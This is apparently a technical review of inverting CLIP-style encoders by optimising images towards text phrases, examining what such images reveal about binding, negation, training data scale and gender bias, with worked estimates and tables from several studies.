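Suppose one search for "a lighthouse" gives a blue sky and another a grey one. The encoder may ignore the colour of the sky. It may instead register the colour but associate both looks with the phrase. Or one of the searches may have stopped too early. Three measurements help to distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Similarity to the phrase | The two images' embeddings | After more steps |
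|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder ignores the difference | Equal | Nearly the same | The difference remains |
| The phrase has several looks | Roughly equal | Clearly different | The difference remains |
| The search is incomplete | Often unequal | Usually different | Scores rise and the difference may disappear |

Two images that each have a similarity of 0.315 to a phrase can have a similarity to each other anywhere between −0.80 and 1, so similarity to the phrase is not enough to compare them. Comparing their embeddings directly is more informative, but the embeddings may also differ because of patterns that people can't see. A researcher can test whether a visible difference affects the embedding by changing only that feature, such as turning the sky in one picture from blue to grey, and encoding the picture again. If the embedding barely changes, the encoder mostly ignores the colour of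 the sky, at least in that picture.

To test whether two looks are separate or lie on a continuous range, a researcher can make a series of pictures with skies between blue and grey and measure how similar each is to the phrase. A clear dip in similarity in the middle of the series suggests separate looks, while a level score suggests a range. Blending the two finished images would not work, because the resulting double exposure could lower the score even if both images showed the same look.

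The CLIP⁻¹ runs reached nearly equal scores, so it is unlikely that some were much less complete than others, although all of them may have stopped equally early. For Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker report that picture quality varies between runs and suspect that the optimisation could be more stable, so incomplete searches probably explain some of that variation. The mirror flips found by Croce and colleagues fit the first explanation best, since a robust encoder may give a picture and its mirror image nearly the same embedding.

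### Searching for several unlike images

New random starts are an inefficient way to look for different associations, because many of the runs may end with the same look. *Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and rewards them for being unlike one another. It compares their activations in one layer of the network. If $h_i(u)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $u$, each image has a table called a Gram matrix:

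$$G_{ij}=\sum_u h_i(u)\,h_j(u)$$

An entry is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places, as filters for fur and for brown might do in a picture of a dog. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the images' Gram matrices, written out as vectors, and reverses the sign:

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

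Because the Gram matrix sums over positions, moving an object across the picture barely changes it. The search therefore gains almost nothing from the small shifts that Croce and colleagues saw. For a phrase $p$, the full objective would be

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\;\sum_a\cos\big(V(x_a),T(p)\big)+\lambda C$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity. A search for "a bank" might then produce both a building and a riverside.

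The diversity term revealed that one neuron in an image classifier responded to several kinds of ball. For another neuron, it produced cats and foxes but also cars, a mixture that a single optimised image could easily have hidden. The term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and it doesn't necessarily separate the variations as a person would, for example by putting footballs in one image and golf balls in another.

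In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ask how different the images should be and by what measure. There is no obvious answer. A useful check is to encode each image separately and compare its similarity to the phrase with that of an image optimised without the diversity term. A much lower score suggests that the diversity term forced the difference.

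The survey also describes varying the images by activating two outputs of a classifier at once. "Castle" with "candles" gave something like a castle on fire, while "piano" with "candles" gave a candle on a piano. Both images strongly activated "candles". A search can also add a second phrase, but that phrase then determines the variation, so the result is weak evidence of the looks that CLIP associates with the first phrase alone.

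### Maximising and sampling

Neither finding several looks nor counting how many runs produce each one shows how strongly CLIP associates them with the phrase. Suppose 70 of 100 searches for "a lighthouse" end with a night scene. Gradient ascent climbs from its starting image towards a nearby maximum, so the 70% is the share of starting images from which the search reaches a night scene. *Feature Visualization* notes that changing how the image is represented can enlarge or shrink the region from which a search reaches each optimum. Switching from pixels to Fourier coefficients could therefore change the 70 to 40 without any change in the encoder. Counts of men and women over 100 runs have the same limitation.

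Maximising also favours extreme examples over typical ones. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes this for a classifier's "cardoon" class, a plant related to the artichoke. When an earlier method searched through a trained generator for images that maximise the class, it tended to produce a close-up of one plant against a green background, even from different random starts. These images resembled the nine real photographs that activated the class most strongly, while randomly chosen photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

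Sampling means drawing images in proportion to their probability rather than looking for the best one. For a phrase, a natural choice is

$$\pi(x)\propto q(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\cos(V(x),T(p))\big)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability of the image before the phrase is considered, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the match receives. Langevin dynamics draws approximate samples from this distribution by adding noise to every gradient step:

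$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\big[\log q(x)+\beta\cos(V(x),T(p))\big]+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. Without the noise, the image settles at a maximum. With it, the image keeps moving, and over a long run with small steps it spends about the right share of its time near each look. The noise in Direct Ascent Synthesis, by contrast, affects only the copies and doesn't move the underlying image at random.

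Suppose night scenes have a similarity of 0.32 to "a lighthouse" and day scenes 0.30, and both are equally common under $q$. With $\beta=100$, night scenes are $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as day scenes and make up 88% of the samples. With $\beta=10$, they make up only 55%. If day scenes are ten times as common under $q$, the share of night scenes at $\beta=100$ falls to 42%. So the proportions measure strength of association only for a given $q$ and $\beta$.

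A good argument for $\beta=100$ is that CLIP's training ended with a scaling factor of 100. If CLIP had learned its training task perfectly and $q$ were the distribution of its training images, each look would appear as often in the samples as in the training images paired with the phrase. But such a $q$ would have to be a detailed model of hundreds of millions of images. As with other learned priors, its contribution would be hard to separate from CLIP's.

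Sampling is also difficult in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled pixels directly, their learned prior modelled real images poorly and the process moved slowly from one kind of image to another. Sampling a generator's internal vectors instead was faster. In one such version, they gave the prior a weight of 0.00001, the class a weight of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.00001. An exact Langevin step of size 1 would weight the prior and the class equally and use noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Their settings made the process much closer to maximising than to sampling, so the proportions of different looks were not reliable estimates of their probabilities. Later versions still produced considerably more varied images.

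D'Orazio and colleagues compare the random starting weights of CLIP⁻¹ to the noise from which a diffusion model starts. The comparison holds only for the starting point. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into different kinds of images in roughly the proportions found in its training data, whereas CLIP⁻¹ optimises for a high score.

### Differences between encoders

It is still unclear why Fort and Whitaker got such bad images from some CLIP models. Models other than vision transformers worked about as well as transformers, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain this. Nguyen and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that different architectures often need different optimisation settings. A fair comparison would therefore tune the settings for each encoder and try several priors. If an encoder still produced poor images, that would be better evidence that it is hard to invert.

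D'Orazio and colleagues ran CLIP⁻¹ on the same phrases with ViT-B/32, a ResNet version of CLIP and the fine-tuned encoders from CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM. The method worked with all of them, but the comparison consists of a few pictures judged by eye. Croce and colleagues measured results numerically, but for reconstructions of photographs rather than searches for phrases. The table gives the reconstructions' average similarity to the original photographs, measured by the two robust copies of CLIP and a robust version of DINO.

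| Encoder that made the images | Similarity by TeCoA copy | Similarity by FARE copy | Similarity by robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| TeCoA copy of CLIP | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| FARE copy of CLIP | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Robust DINO | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The two robust copies of CLIP agree closely, as expected, since both were fine-tuned from one model on the same photographs. Agreement with robust DINO is weaker but still far above its score for ordinary CLIP's noise-like images. In the TeCoA column, however, even those noise-like images score 0.64, so the 0.82 for robust DINO is weaker evidence of agreement. The results suggest that robust encoders with different training share much of their visible content but not all of it, so a picture from one encoder is limited evidence about another.

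### Newer encoders

Most of the evidence on inverting phrases comes from OpenAI's 2021 models and closely related models. No published study appears to have inverted a phrase by optimising pixels through SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, two widely used encoder families from 2025. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with the multimodal embedding models of 2025 and 2026.

Findings may not carry over between the CLIP and SigLIP families. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, was trained to score each image-text pair separately, whereas CLIP was trained to rank the captions in a batch. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether encoders score a correct caption higher than one with a changed object, colour or number. When the object was changed, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored the correct caption higher in 95.5% of cases and a SigLIP model in 46.6%, where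 chance is 50%. SigLIP 2 did better than SigLIP but worse than CLIP. The SigLIP result is surprising because the model classifies photographs well, which also requires matching an image to the right object name. The result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that similarity scores may behave differently in the two families.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) comes closer to inversion. It compares SigLIP and SigLIP 2 by reconstructing images from their features at four resolutions, but those features come from existing images rather than phrases. SigLIP 2's training added captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked parts to the original objective. *Perception Encoder* (2025) includes "feature visualisations", but these are colour maps in which similar features have similar colours, not optimised images.

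Pixel optimisation works on other recent models. The personal blog post *playing with vision embeddings* applies it with augmentations to DINOv3, a later model in the DINO family, using a point in the embedding space as the target. *MIMIC* (2025) starts from random noise and optimises 448 by 448 pixel images until a language model that accepts pictures outputs a chosen word, such as "obelisk". Those images depend on the language model as well as the image encoder, so they don't isolate what a joint embedding associates with the word.

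## What the images show about objects, word order and negation

Researchers have used inverted images to support several claims about how CLIP handles language. Most of the examples come from Kazemi and colleagues, who mainly used OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The negated and indefinite prompts come from D'Orazio and colleagues, who used ViT-B/32 in CLIP⁻¹. The last column lists evidence that doesn't depend on inverted images.

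| Subject | Example prompt | Published pictures | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending concepts | "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" | One for most prompts | Partial: naming the colours of oddly coloured fruit |
| Emotion | "an interested person" | One | None reported |
| Action | "A person jumping in a park" | One | None reported |
| Word order | "A big dog chasing a small kitten" | One | Tests with swapped captions |
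| Negation | "This is not a photo of a dog" | Two for each of five prompts | Multiple-choice tests with negated captions |
| Indefinite phrases | "An abstract and unrecognizable object" | Two for each of five prompts | None reported |
| Amount of training data | Several | A few from each of three models | None reported |

### Blended concepts

Kazemi and colleagues inverted phrases for things that don't exist, including a tortoise dressed as a wizard and a snail made of harp. They report that the pictures combine the parts convincingly, and that one of a panda "perfectly captures its intended meaning". A prompt about an astronaut on an alien planet also worked with several other CLIP models. The researchers judged the pictures they published themselves, and they don't say how many prompts failed.

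They could have predicted this result because, as they note, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had already blended concepts in 2021. Some independent evidence also suggests that CLIP can recognise an unusual combination. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, made pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours and had CLIP choose each one's colour from five options. With one object in the picture, CLIP was right about 80% of the time, compared with 93% for natural colours.

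However, a coherent blend doesn't require much understanding of language. The panda prompt has only one character, so "mad scientist" can only describe the panda. An encoder that treated the phrase as an unordered list of words would favour the same picture. A harder test would be "a panda in a lab coat next to a scientist in a fur coat", where the clothes could end up on the wrong character.

### Emotions and actions

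For "an interested person", Kazemi and colleagues got a face with enlarged ears, which they interpret as a sign of attentive listening. For "A person jumping in a park", the person was blurred, and they interpret the blur as depicting the jump.

The link between the ears and interest looks like an explanation made up after seeing the picture. Someone asked beforehand how an interested person would look might have suggested wide eyes, raised eyebrows or a forward lean. If the picture had shown a large mouth, one could have said that interested people ask questions. Distorted features are also common in optimised images, so the ears may have nothing to do with interest.

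Blur is a more reasonable prediction for a jump, because fast movement often blurs photographs, but feet off the ground would have been at least as good. The search's smoothness penalty and random shifts could also have caused the blur.

Both interpretations would be easy to test. A researcher could make 50 pictures each for "an interested person", "a bored person" and "a person", and have people who don't know the prompts measure the ears. The researcher could also enlarge the ears in ordinary photographs and check whether their similarity to "an interested person" rises by more than their similarity to "a person". Blurring photographs would test the interpretation for jumping in the same way. Kazemi and colleagues report no such controls, so both interpretations are only hypotheses.

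### Dogs, kittens and word order

The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence. Their second example of a wrong association is a mannequin in a black leather jacket and a gold pleated skirt, but they don't say what went wrong.

The kitten picture alone is weak evidence. An encoder that ignored which animal was big would still give the right arrangement about half the time, so it would take many runs to distinguish it from one that usually gets the arrangement right. Selection also matters, because an encoder that handled 90% of such prompts correctly would still fail at least once in ten prompts about 65% of the time.

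Tests that don't involve making pictures support the conclusion much better. Yamada and colleagues placed two fruits or vegetables side by side in 494 images and had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]". When the objects had their natural colours, CLIP filled in the right colour in only 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. Given a lemon and an aubergine, it typically completed the sentence about the lemon with "purple".

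Their explanation is that "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "purple" also accounts for the aubergine. When they gave the objects unnatural colours, this association no longer helped, and CLIP chose the correct colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. It could detect both colours but did not reliably match each one to its object, a task researchers call binding.

This explanation's prediction for the dog and the kitten is less clear. Kittens are usually smaller than dogs, so learned associations might favour the correct picture. But because "kitten" already implies small, the explicit size words might favour unusual sizes. Since the explanation can fit either outcome, one picture gives it little support.

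Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested binding on a larger scale in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). For each image, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the same words rearranged, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". They then fine-tuned CLIP with rearranged captions as wrong answers and called the result NegCLIP.

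| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects, 23,937 cases | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Properties of objects, 28,748 cases | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Original caption among five orderings, MS-COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Original caption among five orderings, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP is better than chance on all four tests, so it doesn't ignore word order completely. But telling a normal caption from a scrambled one may require only some sensitivity to ordinary phrasing. The test of properties is closest to the kitten example, and CLIP's score on it improved least with fine-tuning. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) found the same pattern with a different fine-tuning method, which improved CLIP's score by 21.9% for word order but only 5.8% for properties.

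### Why the objective allows the swap

CLIP's training does little to teach it binding. If the wrong captions in a batch are about ships and kitchens, the words "dog" and "kitten" are enough to identify the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models could still do well at matching images with captions whose words had been shuffled.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on this incentive. In a simplified version of the training, with one wrong caption per image, a model that ignores binding can have a loss higher by at most

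$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that becomes tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Here $\pi$ is how often the training deliberately uses a swapped caption as the wrong one, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is how often a random wrong caption happens to contain the same words. If the two add up to one in 10,000, learning to bind lowers the loss by at most about 0.00007, whereas pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

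Lo also uses a limit that applies directly to inversion. Let $\hat t$ be the embedding of "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and $\hat t'$ that of the phrase with "big" and "small" swapped, both scaled to length 1. For any image $x$, with embedding $\hat e$ also of length 1,

$$|\hat e\cdot\hat t-\hat e\cdot\hat t'|\le\|\hat t-\hat t'\|$$

If the two phrases have a similarity of 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.2, so an image's similarity scores with the two phrases can differ by at most 0.2. If the text encoder ignored word order, the two searches would have the same target, and any difference between their pictures would be random. A researcher can therefore measure how far apart the encoder places the phrases before making any picture. Lo measured this distance for swapped captions in the text encoders of 18 models. In a comparison on 14 of them, the average distance for each type of caption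 change correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on a standard benchmark.

A researcher could help explain the kitten picture by encoding it and comparing its similarity to the original prompt and to the swapped one. Nearly equal scores would mean that CLIP's scores depend little on the arrangement. If the swapped prompt scores clearly higher, CLIP does distinguish the two arrangements, and the search failed to find a better image for the original prompt.

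### Newer encoders

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each example has two images and two captions that differ only in a swap, such as which of two objects is large. To pass, an encoder must match both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images. An encoder that scored at random would pass one time in six, or 16.7%.

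| Encoder | Colour | Size | Average of four categories | Average when matching image crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| Perception Encoder ViT-B/16 | 5.9% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 44.7% |
| Perception Encoder ViT-G/14 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 52.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 3.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% | 47.6% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 6.0% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 56.4% |

The newer encoders do somewhat better than CLIP but still fail most of the time, and larger models aren't reliably better. All the scores in the first three columns are below chance. This can happen if an encoder barely distinguishes the two captions, because one image may then score slightly higher with both captions.

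For the last column, Miranda and colleagues divided each caption into phrases such as "black cat", matched each phrase to its best-fitting crop of the image and averaged the similarities. This greatly improved the results without changing the encoders. For example, CLIP's score for colour rose from 1.5% to 76.5%. But scores for size ranged from only 4.7% to 18.1%, perhaps because a close crop removes the other object that shows how large something is.

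So the encoders can recognise the parts of a scene, but comparing one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption loses much of the binding. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) states a similar conclusion. Inversion maximises this overall similarity, so a wrong arrangement in an inverted image doesn't show that the image encoder lacks information about it.

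Results for the SigLIP family vary between benchmarks. *Auto-Comp* (2026) finds that SigLIP models consistently outperform models trained with CLIP's objective, but still make many binding errors. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports strong results for SigLIP on two other tests of how models combine words. This variation makes it hard to predict whether optimising an image with SigLIP 2 would also produce a big kitten.

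### "This is not a photo of a dog"

D'Orazio and colleagues inverted five prompts of the form "This is not a photo of…", for a dog, food, a car, a building and an animal. They used both the full version of CLIP⁻¹ and the plain version, which uses no real images. They show the starting and final picture for each, aiming to find out which visual cues CLIP relies on when a prompt is unlike its training data. They don't describe the results or count how many final pictures contain the negated object.

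Direct tests suggest that optimising an image for a negated phrase would often produce the object the phrase excludes. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark in which models choose among four captions for an image, some of them with negation. On photographs from MS-COCO, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing, and this was the best result among the five CLIP models tested.

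On another collection, VOC2007, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right caption named something in the picture, but only 3% when the right caption said that something was absent. The second score is so far below chance because the wrong captions named things that were in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, a model that overlooks "not" will choose "This image does not include a dog" over a true statement that there is no cat.

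CLIP's text encoder is partly sensitive to "not". *Not Just What's There* (2026) found that sentences such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" have embeddings that are close together but still look separable. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how far "not" shifts a concept's embedding and found that the shift was 31% as long as the embedding itself. The shifts for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.62, so they point in broadly the same direction.

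This is enough to estimate the effect on a search. Let $\hat t_X$ be the embedding of "a dog", scaled to length 1, and $\Delta$ the shift caused by "not". If the negated phrase also has length 1, its similarity to an image with embedding $\hat e$ is

$$\hat e\cdot\hat t_{\text{not }X}=\hat e\cdot\hat t_X+\hat e\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is the objective of an ordinary search for a dog. With a shift of length 0.31, "a dog" and "not a dog" have a similarity of $1-0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95. An image that matched "a dog" perfectly would therefore have a similarity of 0.95 to "not a dog", far above the usual similarity between a photograph and its own caption. Subtracting the similarity to "a dog" from the objective, as in a negative prompt, should keep dogs out of a picture much more effectively than adding the word "not".

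A dog in the final picture would still be ambiguous. A painting of a dog fits the phrase "not a photo of a dog". People also seldom mention absent things in captions without a reason, so a web image captioned "not a dog" might well show a wolf or a dog-shaped cake. In that case, the inverted image would reflect an association in the training data, even though it contradicts the phrase's literal meaning.

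If the full version of CLIP⁻¹ produces a dog for "This is not a photo of a dog", the dog could also come from the retrieved images, because captions about dogs are likely to be among the closest to that phrase. Only the plain version can provide good evidence that a dog came from CLIP.

Negation remains difficult for later models. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement with larger CLIP models or with SigLIP. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that LongCLIP and SmartCLIP, two CLIP-based models designed for longer captions, averaged 35.3% and 28.4% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions before further training. In *Negation Matters*, Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026) used CLIP to search a collection of images for "An image of a dog not on a beach", and the top five results all showed beaches.

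Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's MS-COCO score from 39% to 54% by fine-tuning it on millions of captions with negation. NegCLIP, which was trained on word order, scored only 29% before this fine-tuning, so learning to bind words to objects doesn't automatically teach a model negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction in CLIP's space associated with negation and used it to steer the model without fine-tuning. They also warn that image-search scores are an unreliable test of negation, so the multiple-choice results are stronger evidence than a small drop in search accuracy.

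### Indefinite phrases

D'Orazio and colleagues also inverted five phrases that don't describe anything definite, including "A structure with impossible geometry" and "An object without any definable attributes". Again, they show the pictures without interpreting them individually.

Prompts such as "An abstract and unrecognizable object" are hard to evaluate because a failed search can also produce an unrecognisable shape. CLIP may associate the phrase with such shapes, or the search may have failed to find anything better. To count as a success, the picture should at least match the phrase better than unrecognisable images from failed searches for other phrases do.

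Some of the phrases also have familiar visual associations. "Abstract" is a common word in captions of paintings, and "impossible geometry" may be associated with drawings of endless staircases. A search could therefore produce a recognisable style even if CLIP does not represent the idea of an unrecognisable object. "A fictional entity that does not resemble anything real" poses a further problem because it contains a negation.

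### The amount of training data

Kazemi and colleagues also compared three CLIP models that all use a ResNet-50 image encoder. Inversion produced poor images from the models trained on 12 million and 15 million image-text pairs, and better ones from OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million. The researchers suggest that the success of inversion depends closely on the scale of the training data, and speculate that this is why inverting CLIP produces better pictures than inverting classifiers trained on ImageNet.

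More data is a plausible cause, since a model trained on few pictures of castles can't have learned much about how they vary. But the three collections also differ in where their images came from, how their captions were written and which subjects they cover. Image quality varies between CLIP models for other reasons too, so three models are too few to establish a trend.

A better experiment would be to train the same architecture on random samples of 12, 40 and 400 million pairs from one collection, with the same number of training steps. Researchers would then tune the search for each model and test whether an unrelated encoder could match the pictures to their prompts. For now, the effect of scale is a reasonable guess based on a visual comparison.

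### Discoveries and illustrations

The findings about word order and negation are well established, but researchers knew them before inverted images illustrated them. The studies by Yamada and colleagues and by Yuksekgonul and colleagues date from 2022, two years before the kitten picture, which Kazemi and colleagues present as another instance of what Yamada's group had found. NegBench also appeared before the CLIP⁻¹ paper. The blends illustrate an ability that people already knew from image generators and CLIP-guided art.

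The enlarged ears and the blurred jumper are the best candidates for discoveries, because they suggest specific associations that the other tests weren't designed to find. They have the least support of any of the findings, however. The comparison of training data also suggests a new hypothesis, but testing it would require a controlled experiment.

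## What the images show about people, gender and sexual content

When Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP, their pictures for several neutral phrases showed almost only men or almost only women, and a safety filter often flagged their pictures for the names of famous women as sexual. They made 100 pictures for each of these phrases, so the results are less open to selective reporting than the single pictures of the kitten or the enlarged ears. But the software that did the counting was itself based on CLIP.

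### Men and women in the inverted images

For the gender counts, Kazemi and colleagues inverted ten phrases with ViT-B/16, starting each time from different random noise. They then used ViT-B/32, another of OpenAI's CLIP models, to label each picture "man" or "woman".

| Phrase | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 96 | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 97 | 3 |
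| A person with a high-paying job | 96 | 4 |
| A successful student in university | 98 | 2 |
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 0 | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher in the colorful classroom | 0 | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 0 | 100 |
| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 99 | 1 |
| A construction worker at a bustling construction site | 99 | 1 |
| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 97 | 3 |

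One caption in the paper says that all 100 pictures of the student showed men, but the main text and the table give 98.

A low-paying job, a high-paying job and a criminal all gave almost the same count, so the student result may not show that CLIP associates success with men. A simpler explanation is that CLIP defaults to men for any person whose gender the phrase leaves open. Inverting "a person" and "a student in university" would test this, but the paper has no such baseline. The results for nurses, teachers and midwives show that some jobs reverse the default. The midwife result is less clear, because a delivery room normally also contains a woman giving birth, and the label applies to the whole picture.

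### How a slight lean becomes 98 out of 100

The counts say little about how strongly CLIP associates a phrase with one gender. Suppose $g$ measures how masculine the student in a picture looks, from −1 to 1, and the picture's similarity to the phrase is

$$0.30+b\,g$$

A search for the highest similarity ends at $g=1$ for any positive $b$, whether $b$ is 0.001 or 0.1. It would produce an image of a man every time, even if the encoder barely distinguished male from female students.

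Real searches are less uniform because they start from different noise. Suppose the best image of a man that a run can find scores $\delta$ higher on average than the best image of a woman, and this gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. If the gap is normally distributed, the share of runs that end with a man is $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the repeated runs of CLIP⁻¹, similarity to a single phrase varied by 0.006. If that is the standard deviation of each score and the two scores vary independently, $\sigma$ is about 0.0085.

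| Average advantage of a man, $\delta$ | Runs that end with a man |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% |

The 98 male students would correspond to an advantage of about 0.017. A photograph is typically about 0.15 more similar to its own caption than to a random one. The 100 female nurses are compatible with any advantage for women above about 0.016, including one ten times as large. These figures are only illustrative, because the value of $\sigma$ comes from a different search method and one phrase. Whatever the value of $\sigma$, a count stops being informative about the size of the advantage once nearly every run gives the same answer.

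Near-total gender splits can also occur without maximisation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 images for each of 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion, which samples images instead of searching for the best match. Men made up 94% to 100% of the firefighters and 97% to 100% of the construction workers. In the United States, men actually hold 92% of firefighter jobs and 96% of construction worker jobs.

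The generators gave much more mixed results for other jobs. In 16 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, the share of men was between 40.2% and 59.8%, whereas for all ten inverted phrases it was either at most 4% or at least 96%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kazemi and colleagues mostly chose strongly stereotyped jobs. A better test would invert phrases for jobs such as hair stylist, for which the generators produced between 52% and 70% men. If inversion still gave nearly all men or nearly all women, that would suggest the method was exaggerating a weak association.

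### A CLIP model as the judge

OpenAI trained ViT-B/32 on the same collection of images as the ViT-B/16 model that produced the pictures. If both models associate fire engines with men, ViT-B/32 may label a firefighter "man" because of the fire engine, even when a helmet and smoke hide the face. The label would then repeat the association the experiment was meant to detect. The sorting also had no category for unclear pictures.

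As a partial check, Kazemi and colleagues added "female" to each phrase, and ViT-B/32 labelled all 100 pictures "woman", even for firefighters and mechanics. When they added "male", it labelled between 98 and 100 of them "man", even for nurses. So the setting alone doesn't determine the label. But pictures optimised for a stated gender probably contain much stronger gender cues than those for a neutral phrase. Some of these cues may be invisible to people, such as fine patterns that both encoders respond to, or may be traces of the written word "female".

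A neutral phrase is more likely to produce ambiguous figures, where a shared bias matters most. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports this kind of bias in models that combine images and language. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023) tested the sorting model, ViT-B/32, and found that it recognises some concepts better when they appear with one gender than with the other.

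Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with a more careful labelling model in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They fine-tuned a SigLIP encoder to sort pictures of people into "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear", then compared its labels with two people's labels for 648 images. The model never confused men with women. But where people had answered "unclear", it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing, even if most of the person was hidden.

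Human judges who don't know the phrases could label a sample of the inverted pictures, with "unclear" as an option. Even a small check would help. In the Stable Diffusion study, one author labelled 50 of the images and agreed with the automatic labels on 48.

### Gender bias measured without inversion

A researcher can measure how far a word leans towards one gender by comparing it with ordinary photographs. Girrbach and colleagues did this for a word $c$ with sets $F$ and $M$ of photographs of women and men:

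$$d(c)=\frac{\displaystyle\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(V(x),T(c))-\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in M}\cos(V(x),T(c))}{\displaystyle\operatorname*{sd}_{x\in F\cup M}\cos(V(x),T(c))}$$

A positive $d$ means that the word matches photographs of women better on average. Unlike a count of inverted images, $d$ distinguishes a small difference from a large one. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses the difference relative to how much the word's similarity varies between photographs.

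They then compared $d$ with the training data of an open ViT-B/32. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, they found the LAION-400M captions containing the word and calculated what share of the accompanying single-gender images showed women. A straight-line fit to this share explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in $d$, depending on the photographs used for the test. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also finds a link between the bias of such encoders and their training data.

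Girrbach and colleagues estimate that 42% of the people in LAION-400M are men and 35% are women, with the rest mostly unclear. They attribute CLIP's male default to this imbalance. The imbalance is far smaller than the one in the inverted images of students, as one would expect if maximisation exaggerates a small bias. They also found that men appear with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their overall share, so the inverted images of criminals may show men because of a specific association as well as the default.

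Real photographs also have confounds. For example, the men in a collection may appear outdoors more often than the women. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examines how such incidental features distort measurements of gender bias. Inversion doesn't require test photographs, but the search method can affect its results.

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found a significant association between gender and career in CLIP's image embeddings, whereas the associations it found in the text embeddings were mainly between gender and science or involved race. An inverted image depends on both encoders, so a developer who uses only the text encoder to guide an image generator can't assume that the generator will inherit the gender split in the inverted images.

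### Flagged images for nine famous names

Kazemi and colleagues also inverted the names of five famous women and four famous men, 100 times each. They then ran the results through Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which blocks sexual images. They repeated this with three ViT-B/16 models that differed in their training data.

| Training data | Flagged per 100, five women: average (range) | Flagged per 100, four men: average (range) |
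|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 66 (9–94) | 14 (7–22) |
| LAION-2B | 17 (6–43) | 11 (1–25) |
| LAION-400M | 37 (20–53) | 11 (3–19) |

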